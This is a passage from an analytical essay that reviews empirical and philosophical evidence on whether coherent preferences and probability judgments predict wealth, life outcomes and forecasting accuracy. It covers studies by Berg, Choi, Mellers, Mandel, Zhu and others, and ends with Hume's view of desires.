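Experiments without arbitrage give the defender some support. Cox and Grether (1996) found that reversals became much less common over five rounds of an auction. But *Preference reversals and disparities between willingness to pay and willingness to accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) found no decline over six market rounds with real money. In a third study, market experience removed the usual reversal but made the opposite one more common. People seem to correct themselves more reliably when someone takes their money, although these experiments differed in other ways too.

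On both readings, the loss is small when people can see it. At $2 a round, someone who catches on after three rounds has lost $6. The readings imply different outcomes outside the laboratory, where people may choose a pension or a mortgage only once or twice and never find out what an inconsistency cost them. The experiments cannot show what happens there, because participants lost money immediately and had several chances to adjust.

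Some inconsistencies may also be worth accepting. Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among Inconsistent Rationalities?*, describe a shopper who prefers item A to B and B to C, but who looks only at the first and last items in a long catalogue and takes the better one. If the catalogue starts with C and ends with B, the shopper takes B, even though A is somewhere inside. If the same items are reordered so that A is first and C is last, the shopper takes A. The two choices contradict each other, and in the first case the shopper missed something better. But if A is worth only 50 cents more than B and reading the whole catalogue takes an hour, the shortcut is sensible.

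### Do inconsistent people earn more?

Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2010), in *Inconsistency Pays?*, found that inconsistent people did better. They had 881 people in Canada make 40 choices between a smaller payment sooner and a larger one later, and 32 choices involving gambles. They then calculated what each person's choices were worth on average, discounting later payments by 5% a year.

People counted as time-inconsistent if the return they demanded for waiting a month or a year changed when both payment dates moved further into the future. By this measure, 758 people were inconsistent and 123 were consistent. The inconsistent people's choices were worth $213 more than the consistent people's. The average for the whole group was $4,574.

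Berg and colleagues also found 553 people who violated expected utility theory, the standard theory of coherent choice between gambles. The theory requires people to rank gambles by their average utility, where utility is a number for how much an outcome is worth to them. The people who violated it made choices worth $112 more than other people's.

Risk-taking explains part of the second result. Cautious people often accept a gamble only if it offers a higher average payoff, so people who take more risks tend to score higher when researchers add up average payoffs. When Berg and colleagues analyzed both kinds of inconsistency together, people who violated expected utility theory had a $97 advantage. It fell to $57 when they adjusted for how much risk each person took, and to $47 when they also adjusted for income, schooling and other differences. The advantage for time-inconsistent people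 stayed at about $197 throughout.

Patience probably explains that $197, and the analysis did not control for it. Every later payment offered a return of at least 5% a year, the discount rate that Berg and colleagues used, so waiting never lowered a person's score. Suppose someone chooses between $65 today and $130 in a year, and then between $65 in a year and $130 in two years. Waiting adds about $59 to the score in the first choice and $56 in the second.

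| Choices | Consistent? | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Never waits | Yes | $0 |
| Takes the $65 today, but waits in the second choice | No | $56 |
| Always waits | Yes | $115 |

The inconsistent person does better than the consistently impatient one but worse than the consistently patient one. Berg and colleagues say that consistent people scored poorly because most of them were consistently impatient or risk-averse. So the experiment is good evidence that coherent people can do badly, but it does not show that anyone would earn more by becoming incoherent.

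Some of the people who supposedly broke expected utility theory may not have been incoherent. One test used two choices. In the first, 768 of the 881 people took $60 for sure over an even chance of $120 or nothing. Of these, 409 then turned down a sure $60 for an even chance of $80 or $40. Berg and colleagues treat avoiding risk in one choice and seeking it in the other as impossible under expected utility theory unless the person is indifferent to risk. But suppose someone's utilities for $0, $40, $60, $80 and $120 are 0, 50, 55, 62 and 65. The sure $60 then has a utility of 55, which is higher than the first gamble's average of 32.5 but lower than the second gamble's 56. These utilities are odd but coherent. This pair of choices accounts for 422 of the 553 violators, though some of them may also have failed other tests.

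Six months later, 156 people answered the same 72 questions again, but the results are hard to interpret. Berg and colleagues report that the median person changed 57.5 answers. People who flipped a coin each time would change only about 36, so the figure may be the number of answers that stayed the same. Either way, the link between changed answers and payoffs was no longer statistically significant after controlling for risk and the other inconsistencies.

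Choices about money may also be a poor test of time inconsistency. In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) found very little of it when people chose between payments on different dates, but considerably more when they chose when to do real work. Someone who keeps putting off a tax return might therefore look consistent in an experiment about money.

### Consistent choices and household wealth

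Incoherence can waste money even if no one sets out to exploit it. Suppose meat costs $1 a kilo and vegetables cost $2 one week, and the prices are reversed the next. A shopper buys 2 kilos of meat and 4 of vegetables in the first week, then 4 kilos of meat and 2 of vegetables in the second. Each basket costs $10. But each week the other basket would have cost only $8, so the shopper's choices imply that each basket is better than the other. The shopper could have bought the same food for $16 instead of $20 by buying the baskets in the opposite order.

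Economists measure this kind of inconsistency by how much they would have to shrink a person's budgets to make the contradictions disappear. A perfectly consistent person scores 1, and the shopper in the example scores 0.8. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014) reports this score for 1,182 Dutch adults. Each person made 25 choices about how to divide points between two accounts, knowing that only one of the accounts, picked at random, would pay out. The exchange rate between the accounts varied between choices. The average score was 0.881.

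Choi and colleagues then compared household wealth with the score of the person who managed each household's finances. In their main analysis of 517 households, a score one standard deviation higher went with about 18% more wealth among households with similar incomes, education, occupations and family structures. Other versions of the analysis gave figures between 15% and 19%. For the median household, which had about €93,000, an 18% difference would be around €17,000.

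This is much closer to the success that ecological rationality is about than a computed payoff in an experiment is. It also doesn't seem to be a reward for taking risks, since people who took more risk in the Dutch experiment had slightly less wealth, although that difference could have been due to chance.

Choi and colleagues tested whether education or income could explain the link, since more educated and better-paid people were more consistent. Removing education from the analysis barely changed the link, which also remained after they controlled for past income, conscientiousness and attitudes to risk.

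Ability is harder to rule out. The only measure of it was three trick questions, such as the price of a ball when a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Each extra correct answer went with about 12% more wealth, and accounting for these answers somewhat weakened the link between wealth and consistency. Many people had not answered the questions, so the analysis used the average score for them. A better test of ability, taken by everyone, might have weakened the link further.

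People can also choose consistently but badly. Someone who always puts every point in the first account gets a perfect score for consistency, even when the second account pays more. Choi and colleagues devised a stricter score that penalises this, but adding it to the ordinary score did not help them predict wealth.

Some researchers have interpreted consistency as a general skill that helps people with all sorts of decisions. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. They compared how consistently each person chose in an investment task with how consistently they had bought meat and vegetables over 24 months. The two scores were uncorrelated, and three other ways of measuring consistency gave the same result.

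This is a serious problem for the idea of a single skill, but the supermarket scores were very noisy. Chen and colleagues shuffled each customer's spending patterns between months to see how consistent random shopping would look. Only 23% of customers were clearly more consistent than their shuffled data, compared with 77% in the investment task. In another group of customers, supermarket scores from different years had correlations of only 0.11 to 0.19, and scores that unreliable cannot be strongly related to anything else. Season also affected the scores, though wanting more vegetables in summer is not incoherent.

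The supermarket scores suggest that the waste could be small. The average score was 0.946, and customers spent about 482 yuan a month on meat and vegetables. Even if all the inconsistency was waste, it would amount to 5.4% of that spending, or 26 yuan (about $4) a month.

### Decision-making competence

Another line of research looks at a wider range of skills and misfortunes. In *Decision-making competence*, Parker and Fischhoff (2005) gave young people seven tasks from research on decision making to see whether the same people did well on all of them and whether their scores were related to their lives. Those with higher scores were less likely to report delinquency or drug use.

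A version for adults followed in 2007. The researchers gave six tasks to 360 people in Pittsburgh and asked which of 41 bad outcomes they had experienced, from sunburn blisters to bankruptcy. Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff (2015), in *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence*, analysed each outcome separately. High scorers were less likely to report 33 of the 41, and on average the outcomes were 7.5% less likely for them. But they were more likely to have had over $5,000 of credit card debt and to have got lost while driving.

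These results are weaker evidence about coherence than they seem, because only some of the tasks test it. One tests whether people's probabilities fit together, and another whether their answers change when the wording does. Others test accuracy, such as how well people judge the extent of their own knowledge or guess what their peers think of stealing. Results for the separate tasks broadly follow the same pattern, but most of the evidence concerns the combined score. Arkes and colleagues instead dismissed the 2005 study because it did not show that people who were incoherent about a subject had worse outcomes in that subject.

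Poverty could also explain much of the link. Competence correlated at −0.52 with low socio-economic status, and poor people may face eviction or bankruptcy however well they decide. The link with most outcomes weakened when the researchers controlled for age and status. They judged status only by which community organisation had recruited the person, so the control probably missed a lot. But *Decision-Making Competence* (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff, 2020) reports that the link between the total scores remained after controlling for status and tests of reasoning and reading. Intelligence therefore seems unlikely to be the whole explanation.

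### Separating cause from correlation

Following people over time helps only a little. In *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence*, Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues tested people's decision-making competence at 19 and again at 30, and those who did well the first time tended to do well the second. Competence measured at age 10 or 11 has also predicted trouble getting on with other people two years later. Because the scores came first, it is less likely that the bad outcomes caused them. But intelligence and family background are also present from early on, and could affect both the scores and the outcomes.

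Researchers could instead improve some people's competence and see whether their lives go better. One high-school history course that taught decision-making through the choices of historical figures raised students' scores. But it also taught them more history, so if they later had less debt, it would be hard to say whether coherence was the reason.

A better experiment would change coherence and as little else as possible. Researchers could recruit people who are choosing savings accounts and insurance, and randomly give half of them a program that points out contradictions in their choices without saying which choice is better. The other half would spend the same amount of time reviewing their choices without the program. If the first group had more money several years later, coherence would be the most likely cause. The experiment would need to be large, though. The Dutch study found a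 fairly clear link between coherence and wealth with 517 households, but finding an effect half that size as clearly would require about 2,000.

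## Whether coherent judges are more accurate

The studies of wealth and bad outcomes tested whether coherent people are more successful, not whether they are more accurate. The accuracy-dominance theorem does not show whether they are more accurate either, because it does not compare one person with another. Coherent people will be more accurate on average only if they also tend to know more.

### Early studies found little

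George Wright and his colleagues looked for a link between coherence and accuracy in several studies between 1987 and 1994. Collins and colleagues report that Wright's team found no consistent correlation and concluded in 1994 that a person's coherence might not predict his or her accuracy.

The 1994 results were less negative than that conclusion suggests. Thirty-five students forecast the last three rounds of the 1989 World Snooker Championship. The researchers measured coherence in three ways, each comparing a student's probabilities for combinations of results with what the student's simpler judgments implied. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (Zhu, Newall and colleagues, 2022) reports that the three measures had correlations of 0.22, 0.39 and 0.39 with the number of correct predictions.

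Collins and colleagues criticise the Wright studies for using samples that were too small and measures of accuracy and coherence that did not match. With 35 people, a true correlation of 0.3 would reach statistical significance only about 42% of the time. The accuracy score squared each error before averaging, so errors in opposite directions added up, but the coherence score was a plain average, so they cancelled out. A student whose probabilities summed to 120% for one match and 80% for another would have counted as perfectly coherent.

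Another flaw could have made the link look stronger than it was. Accurate probabilities are automatically coherent, so a researcher who measures accuracy and coherence from the same answers may find a correlation even if the answers are meaningless. When Zhu and colleagues simulated students who answered at random, they found correlations of 0.19 and 0.24 on two of the measures. On the remaining measure, the random answers showed no correlation, while the real students' answers showed a correlation of 0.39. The snooker study is therefore weak evidence for a link.

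*Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians* (Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer, 2016) avoided this problem by measuring coherence and accuracy with different questions. At the annual meeting of the American Economic Association, an interviewer approached men who looked at least 40, nearly all of them economists. To test accuracy, the interviewer asked how likely an American man is to be diagnosed with prostate cancer in his lifetime, and how likely he is to die of it. The published estimates were 17.7% and 2.8%.

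To test coherence, the interviewer gave the men two figures about the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer. Among men in their fifties with no symptoms, 5% test positive the first time and 2.5% have the disease. The interviewer then asked how likely a man with a positive test is to have cancer, and how likely a man with cancer is to test positive. Bayes' rule requires the first answer to be half the second, but it does not determine either one. Out of 1,000 men, 50 test positive and 25 have cancer. If 17 men are in both groups, the answers are 17/50 = 34% and 17/25 = 68%, which match the published estimates. Someone who said 10% and 20% would be just as coherent.

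Among 125 respondents, the correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy was −0.042, effectively zero. The 24 men who got the ratio exactly right were, if anything, less accurate. Their estimates of the lifetime risks were typically off by a factor of about 3.5, compared with 2.5 for everyone else, though this difference could be due to chance. The two least accurate men were both perfectly coherent. Inconsistency also did not predict whether a man had taken the PSA test himself.

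Berg and colleagues point out that their sample gave them a 96.7% chance of detecting a true correlation of one-third. But that is a strong correlation to expect from these questions, because the two scores drew on different knowledge. The coherence score came from a single ratio that an economist can work out without knowing anything about cancer, while the accuracy score came from two medical statistics that can't be worked out by arithmetic.

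The test also compared the men's answers with figures the interviewer had just given them. Of 133 men, 36 said that more than half of those who test positive have cancer, which is impossible if only 25 of the 50 could have it. Some of them may have forgotten the interviewer's numbers, in which case their own beliefs did not necessarily conflict.

### Good forecasters are more coherent

Collins and colleagues report that Tsai and Kirlik did find a link, in 2012, between people's coherence and their accuracy in forecasting the 2011 Major League Baseball series. Collins and colleagues also cite a study of golfers by Weiss and others, but that study is not evidence about probabilistic coherence because, as Mellers and colleagues describe it, it compared putting accuracy with consistency and with the ability to tell different cases apart.

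Mellers and colleagues studied "superforecasters", who had finished in the top 2% for accuracy in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. A research agency of the US intelligence community ran the tournaments, which had thousands of participants. In one survey, 67 superforecasters, 90 regular forecasters and 186 undergraduates answered five problems that required Bayes' rule. In one problem, 10 of every 1,000 engine parts have cracks. A scanner flags 9 of the 10 cracked parts, but also 10 of the 990 sound ones. The chance that a flagged part is cracked is therefore 9/19, or about 47%.

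The table gives the share of each group whose answer was within one percentage point of the correct one.

| Problem | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked engine parts | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| A ball from one of two urns | 34% | 13% | 5% |
| Breast cancer screening | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| A cookie from one of two jars | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| HIV test | 78% | 49% | 44% |

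The superforecasters did better on every problem, but fewer than half of them solved the first three. Those who got a problem wrong were usually about as far off as other people who did. More of the superforecasters evidently knew Bayes' rule or thought to apply it, but those who didn't showed no better intuition for the right answer than other people.

In an earlier survey, superforecasters were also better at choosing informative medical tests. In one question, respondents chose between two tests for a patient with an 80% chance of one disease and a 20% chance of another. One test was more likely to come out positive for the leading diagnosis, but the other distinguished the two diseases better. Among superforecasters, 77% chose the more informative test, compared with 63% of regular forecasters and 54% of undergraduates.

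These are large differences, but the groups differed in other ways too. Superforecasters scored higher than the average forecaster on tests of intelligence and were more motivated. They also worked in teams, while the regular forecasters in the comparison worked alone. The study is good evidence that exceptionally accurate people tend to be more coherent, but it provides less evidence about whether coherence would help identify the better forecasters in an ordinary group.

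Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein tested this more directly in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (2025). They developed a questionnaire, the Coherence Forecasting Scale, to measure how well people understand and apply the rules of probability, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1, and the rule relating the probability of two things both happening to the probability of each. In three forecasting tournaments with rewards, people who scored higher on the scale were more accurate. The scale predicted accuracy better than any other personal or demographic measure that Ho and colleagues collected.

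In a poster, Ho and Budescu (2020) reported results for an early version of the scale. Among 243 users of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website, the correlation between coherence and Brier score was −0.41, so more coherent forecasters tended to make smaller errors. Coherence was associated with about 17% of the variation in accuracy. It predicted accuracy better than tests of numeracy or cognitive reflection (resisting an obvious wrong answer).

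This is stronger evidence than the snooker study because the questionnaire is separate from the forecasts. The scale is also fairly reliable. When people took different versions a week apart, their scores correlated at 0.66 to 0.76, and a single ratio about prostate cancer is unlikely to be that stable. But people who do well on the scale also tend to do well on tests of cognitive reflection and open-mindedness. Coherence may be a sign of careful thinking in general, so teaching someone the rules of probability might not make them a better forecaster.

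### Correcting and weighting forecasts

Anyone who collects forecasts can use coherence to adjust or combine them before the outcomes are known. One method, coherentization, replaces each person's probabilities with the nearest coherent set. Another, coherence weighting, averages several people's forecasts and gives more weight to people whose original probabilities were closer to coherent. Coherentization always improves an incoherent person's Brier score, but weighting may not help, because the most coherent person in a group may be wrong.

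*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) illustrates the procedure with someone who gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to four hypotheses, exactly one of which is true.

1. Add up the probabilities. They come to 1.2, which is 0.2 too much.
2. Spread the excess evenly by subtracting 0.05 from each. The nearest coherent set is 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25.
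3. Measure how far the answers moved. The distance is √(4 × 0.05²) = 0.10.
4. Turn the distance into a weight. Mandel and colleagues use e^(−5 × distance), which here is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. A perfectly coherent person gets a weight of 1.

Now suppose a second judge gives the same hypotheses 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2. These sum to 1, so the second judge's weight is 1. The weighted average for the third hypothesis is

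(0.61 × 0.35 + 1 × 0.5) / (0.61 + 1) ≈ 0.443.

The simple average of 0.35 and 0.5 is 0.425, so weighting moves the group's forecast slightly towards the coherent judge. The effect would be larger if the other judge were less coherent. For example, someone who answered 0.5 for all four hypotheses would have a distance of 0.5 and a weight of only 0.08.

The 5 in the formula sets how strongly incoherence reduces a judge's weight. If it were 0, all judges would have the same weight. If it were 100, the incoherent judge in the example would have a weight of 0.00005, and the coherent judge would in effect decide the group's forecast alone.

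In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) combined the two methods and improved on simple averaging by up to 30%. According to Collins and colleagues, the data came from 58 psychology students. Each student gave probabilities for four related statements on each of 60 topics. The statements on one topic were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that either Armstrong or Aldrin was.

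The researchers had to choose carefully which rule to check, because many people say 50% when they have no idea, a habit forecasters call the "fifty-fifty blip". Someone who gives 50% to both "Armstrong was first" and "Armstrong was not first" is coherent but knows nothing. Karvetski and colleagues got better results by checking whether the probabilities for Armstrong and Aldrin summed to the probability that one of the two was first. A student who says 50% every time fails this test, because the two separate probabilities sum to 100%, not the 50% given for the pair.

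### Intelligence analysts

Mandel and colleagues tried the methods on 50 British intelligence analysts. The analysts read about a captured man from a fictional region with four tribes, two friendly and two hostile. They learned the size of each tribe, how common 12 characteristics were in each, and which of the characteristics the man had. They judged how likely he was to belong to each tribe. Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31% if the characteristics are independent within each tribe.

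Half of the analysts had just learned Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method that intelligence agencies teach for weighing evidence, and had to use it. Their probabilities for the four tribes summed to 177% on average, compared with 154% for the analysts who used no particular method. They were also slightly less accurate, with an average error of 0.26 per probability compared with 0.21. Either difference could be due to chance. But after coherentization the difference in accuracy almost disappeared, so most of it came from the inflated totals.

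Coherentization reduced the analysts' average error by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging the corrected probabilities of all 50 analysts then reduced the error to 0.09, 61% below the original. Weighting the analysts by coherence did slightly worse than weighting them equally.

The 35% reduction is less impressive than it sounds, because when Mandel and colleagues coherentized random probabilities, the error fell by about the same proportion, from 0.33 to 0.21. Someone who ignored all the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would have had an error of 0.135, less than the typical analyst had even after correction. Coherentization removed the excess from the analysts' totals, but it did not help identify the most likely tribe. Averaging did help, because the group's ranking of the tribes became more accurate as more analysts were included. Averaging random answers produced no such improvement.

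### Two ways that coherence can indicate accuracy

Collins and colleagues reanalysed the students' answers about the moon landing and other topics, along with data from 2,858 people who had solved a puzzle about turtles. They randomly drew groups of up to 100 judges from each dataset and compared several ways of weighting them. Before weighting, they adjusted everyone's answers to make them coherent, so any further gain came from weighting alone. In the best cases, weighting reduced the average error by 21.4% for the general knowledge questions and 38.0% for the turtle puzzle. About ten judges were enough to get most of the gain.

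They suggest that coherence can be linked to accuracy causally or diagnostically. The turtle puzzle illustrates the causal link. Participants learned how common two species of turtle were on an island and how often each species carried certain genes, or were given equivalent information in another form. They then had to work out the remaining probabilities. The information was enough to calculate every answer, so people who reasoned by Bayes' rule were both coherent and accurate. The 38% is therefore unsurprising, because a test of coherence is close to a test of accuracy when the rules of probability determine the right answers.

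The general knowledge questions illustrate the diagnostic route, in which coherence is a sign of knowledge and not the reason for it. Nobody can work out from the rules of probability who first walked on the moon. Someone who knows that it was Armstrong will assign a probability of 100% to him, 0% to Aldrin, and 100% to "one of the two". These answers are coherent even if the person has never heard of the probability axioms.

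Weighting by coherence worked better when related questions were far apart, even though spacing them out makes it harder to stay coherent. In one version of the experiment, the students answered related statements one after another. In the other, they answered one statement from every topic before returning to the first, so about 60 questions separated related statements. A student who is guessing can easily make three probabilities fit together if they are on the same page. After 60 other questions, that student has probably forgotten the earlier guesses, but one who knows the answer will give it again. Easy checks also reveal little about AI forecasters, since FutureSearch reports that they catch only very bad ones.

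Coherence on one topic was a poor guide to accuracy on another. When Collins and colleagues weighted students by their coherence on the other 59 topics, the improvement was small if related questions were far apart and almost zero if they were together. This makes sense if coherence reflected knowledge of a particular fact, since someone who knows about the moon landing may know nothing about the next topic. The same kind of weighting worked more reliably in the turtle puzzle, where every answer required the same skill.

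This seems to conflict with the Coherence Forecasting Scale, which predicts accuracy on forecasts unrelated to its questions. But the scale is meant to test understanding of the rules, while the students' answers mostly reflected what they happened to know. Forecasting also requires both knowing relevant facts and combining them properly.

Weighting by coherence can also favour inaccurate people. Four participants in the turtle experiments answered 50% to everything, which was coherent but left them with an average error of about 0.25. Under the harshest weighting formula, groups of 100 were slightly less accurate than groups of 25 in one version of the puzzle, because a larger group was more likely to include one of these four and give their answers a lot of weight. It also cannot distinguish someone who is certain that Aldrin was first from someone who is certain that Armstrong was.

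A forecasting organisation may have better options than selecting forecasters for coherence. In *Developing and Validating a Method of Coherence-Based Judgment Aggregation*, Ho compared many ways of combining forecasts in two samples. Keeping only the most coherent forecasters worked better than the other methods that relied on testing forecasters. A purely statistical method, which used no such tests, did best overall, though methods of that kind were less stable.

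### Mental samples

Zhu and colleagues tested the link between coherence and accuracy in poker players. In Texas hold'em, the dealer turns over three shared cards, called the flop. The players estimated how many flops out of 1,000 would have certain features, such as cards of one, two or three suits. Every flop fits exactly one of these three cases, so the three estimates should sum to 1,000. The players had a minute for each question, and also answered equivalent questions about coloured balls in an urn.

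The 186 experts, recruited from a website for serious players, were both more coherent and more accurate than the 82 novices and occasional players. Within each group, the more coherent people also tended to be more accurate. To avoid the flaw in the snooker study, Zhu and colleagues always compared coherence on one set of questions with accuracy on another. This gave 30 correlations for each group. None was significantly negative, and 25 were significantly positive for the novices, 16 for the occasional players and 27 for the experts.

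Poker experience does not seem to explain the link between coherence and accuracy. The link was present among novices, and adjusting for how often people had played in the past year barely changed it. Zhu and colleagues think the more coherent people had greater mental capacity or tried harder.

They explain how this could work with a model from an earlier paper. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose that people judge a probability by remembering or imagining a few cases. Someone at a village fair who wonders whether they can knock down a coconut might picture one throw and see it succeed. Taken literally, this sample of one implies that success is certain. People avoid such extreme conclusions, according to the model, by moving their estimates towards 50%. If an event happens in M of N imagined cases, the estimate in the simplest version is

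(M + 1) / (N + 2).

One success in one case gives 2/3, and ten successes in ten cases give 11/12.

People who draw more samples are both more accurate and more coherent. The table applies the formula to the suits on a flop and gives the rounded average estimates of someone who draws one sample per question and someone who draws ten.

| Suits on the flop | True probability | Average estimate, 1 sample | Average estimate, 10 samples |
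|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 35% | 12.5% |
| Two | 55% | 51.7% | 54.2% |
| Three | 40% | 46.7% | 41.7% |
| Total | 100% | 133.3% | 108.3% |

A person's estimates also vary around these averages, because they draw new samples for each question. This variation is another source of incoherence that shrinks as the number of samples grows. To reproduce the poker results, Zhu and colleagues assumed that 90% of experts drew ten samples and the rest drew one, while only 30% of the other players drew ten.

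The formula also fits the intelligence analysts' totals quite well, though Zhu and colleagues did not apply it to them. For four possibilities, the average total should be 167% with one sample and 150% with two, and the analysts' totals were 154% and 177%. For two possibilities, the average total should be 100% however many samples a person draws. When the analysts judged only whether the captured man was friendly or hostile, their totals averaged 98% and 95%. Mandel and colleagues explain the pattern with a different theory, in which listing possibilities separately makes each seem better supported.

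Within the model, moving estimates towards 50% improves accuracy but reduces coherence. Suppose that someone draws one sample and that every true probability from 0 to 1 is equally common. The unadjusted estimates, which are always 0 or 1, have an average squared error of 0.167. The adjustment reduces this to 0.056, but it makes the estimates for three possibilities sum to 133% on average instead of 100%. This is an example of Thorstad's tradeoff when the number of samples is fixed. It is compatible with the poker results because drawing more samples can improve both accuracy and coherence.

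Zhu and colleagues then used the model to check whether the earlier studies could have found a link. For the snooker measure on which random answers showed no correlation, the model predicted a correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.39 that Wright's team found. For the prostate cancer study, it predicted a correlation of only 0.086. With a correlation that small, a study of that size would have had a 21% chance of finding a significant result, so the model makes it likely that Berg and colleagues would find none.

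This reconciles the studies, but the economists' consistency on that one ratio would still be almost no help in deciding which of them to believe about prostate cancer. A correlation of 0.086 would account for less than 1% of the differences in accuracy, and detecting it reliably would take more than 1,000 people.

The model can also explain a 2006 study by Reyna and Lloyd, in which doctors with more expertise were more accurate but no more coherent. Expertise might make the cases a doctor imagines more realistic without increasing their number. But the model is harder to test because it can attribute a rise in both qualities to more samples and a rise in accuracy alone to better samples. Zhu and colleagues also chose the numbers of samples to match the poker results instead of measuring how many people drew. A stronger test would estimate how many samples each person draws in one task and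 use that number to predict their coherence and accuracy in another. The estimate could perhaps come from how much a person's answers vary when a question is repeated.

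## Whether preferences can be judged by anything except coherence

Researchers could check the poker players' estimates against the true number of flops, and the economists' beliefs about prostate cancer against medical statistics. No such check seems possible for a preference. The facts usually contradict the belief that a cup of tea has more caffeine than a cup of coffee, but someone who prefers tea has made no claim that they could contradict. If people cannot be inaccurate about what they want, coherence may be the only standard for judging their preferences.

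### Hume's argument

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume gave the classic version of this argument. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching ...". In his view, reason can tell people how to get what they want but not what to want.

*Rational Choice* (Sugden, 1991) explains a modern form of the argument, which relies on what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief ought to fit the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world fits it. If there is no milk in the fridge, someone who believes there is should give up the belief, but someone who wants milk there can keep the desire and go to the shop.

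Hume allowed that a desire can rest on a mistake. A traveller may prefer the train to the plane because they wrongly think the train is cheaper. But the error is in the belief about prices, and the wish to save money is neither true nor false.

Stevens (2008) similarly distinguishes inferences from preferences in *The Evolutionary Biology of Decision Making*. An inference is a judgment about the world, such as how much sugar a fruit contains given its colour, and researchers can test it for both accuracy and coherence. A preference ranks options, such as a small reward now and a larger one later. Stevens says that preferences "have no correspondence criteria", because nothing about the world makes one ranking correct. He adds that even coherence is hard to apply to preferences, since someone who takes the small reward may be consistently following a different rule, such as minimising the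 wait.

Gigerenzer can defend incoherent beliefs by answering that accuracy matters more, but he cannot defend incoherent preferences that way. This helps the defenders of coherence, but they also lose their best argument when they turn to preferences. A cycle of judgments about the size of towns must contain an error, but a cycle of preferences need not. The accuracy theorem does not apply to preferences, so the defenders have to rely mainly on money pumps.

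### Standards from outside

Polonioli replies that Stevens is right only about accuracy. If correspondence includes success, one can judge a preference by what happens to those who have it. But a standard may measure success at a goal that the person does not have. It may also test only whether the person chose good means, and Hume never denied that reason could judge means.

Polonioli's main example is fitness. He quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote in 1987 that a system's desires are "those it ought to have, given its biological needs". People's tastes in partners affect how many descendants they leave, so a biologist could rank those tastes by that number. Stevens says natural selection favours whatever preferences lead to more offspring, so he would agree, though he does not call this correspondence.

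Fitness does test the preference itself, but few people have it as their goal. A couple who want no children and use contraception get what they want but have no offspring. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, suggest why people's goals differ from fitness. A long evolutionary history has established that food is good for people, but only the individual knows where to find food today. It therefore works well for people to want food for its own sake, rather than as a means to fitness, and to use their own information to get it.

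The measures that Arkes and colleagues list, such as health, wealth and a happy marriage, are closer to what people want. Wealth is a fair test of someone's choices if they hope to get rich, but a poor one if they want other things. In Berg and colleagues' Canadian experiment, people who took $65 today instead of $130 in a year scored lower, but those who really preferred the $65 lost nothing by their own standard.

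These measures can also conflict. A lawyer who works 80 hours a week may be richer but less healthy than one who works 40. Judging which of them is doing better requires deciding how much money a year of good health is worth, and that decision is itself a preference.

Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues proposed judging choices by how people feel while living through the results. In a 1993 experiment, they had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, people kept the hand in for 30 seconds longer, while the water warmed slightly but still hurt. Most people chose to repeat the longer trial, though it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. This preference looks mistaken, but a follower of Hume could say that these people wanted less pain and misremembered which trial had been worse, so the mistake was again in a belief.

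Judging preferences by happiness overrules the preference itself only when people knowingly choose to be less happy, as a novelist might if she expects a good book to take years of misery. Calling that choice an error assumes that only happiness counts, a view philosophers call hedonism. Broome (1999) rejects hedonism in *Ethics out of Economics* and shows that happiness is harder to use as a standard than it seems. If a thief takes a lottery prize before the winner hears about it, the winner feels nothing bad but misses out on the pleasures of the money. A hedonist therefore has to compare how people feel with how they would have felt otherwise, and no survey can measure the second.

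Economists usually avoid choosing among these standards by treating people's own preferences as the standard of value, as Sugden (2005) notes in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*. Broome objects that people act on bad information. He brushed his teeth thoroughly twice a day to keep them healthy, until his dentist hinted that he was wearing them out. If the dentist was right, a quick brush would have been better for Broome than the thorough one he preferred.

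The usual way to judge preferences by more than coherence is to ask what a person would prefer if they were well informed and in a rational frame of mind. This standard has the advantage of relying on the person's own goals, but it mostly tests their choice of means. It would correct Broome's belief about brushing but not his wish for healthy teeth, and it would not correct a well-informed person who still preferred the destruction of the world. It also risks circularity, because if a "rational frame of mind" means having coherent preferences, the standard already includes coherence.

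People can have good information and still prefer what is worse for them. Broome imagines a valley where a flood will ruin the farmers on one side of a river, while those on the other side grow rich because they have less competition. Flood defences would keep everyone modestly prosperous. All the farmers have considered the evidence and applied Bayes' rule, but they started out as optimists. Each still thinks the flood will probably hit the other side, so they all oppose the defences.

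Suppose riches are worth 100 to a farmer, modest prosperity 60 and ruin 0. A farmer who is 80% sure of escaping expects 80 without the defences, which is more than the 60 that the defences would secure. Let p be the probability that the flood goes left. Without the defences, the left-side farmers should expect 100(1 − p) and the right-side farmers 100p. These add up to 100, so they cannot both be more than 60. Whatever p is, the defences are better for at least one side, even though every farmer prefers to do without them.

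The farmers agree about what is worth having but disagree about the river. A preference between risky options is partly a belief about what will happen, and that belief can be judged by its accuracy. This still leaves the farmers' desires beyond criticism, as Hume thought desires were.

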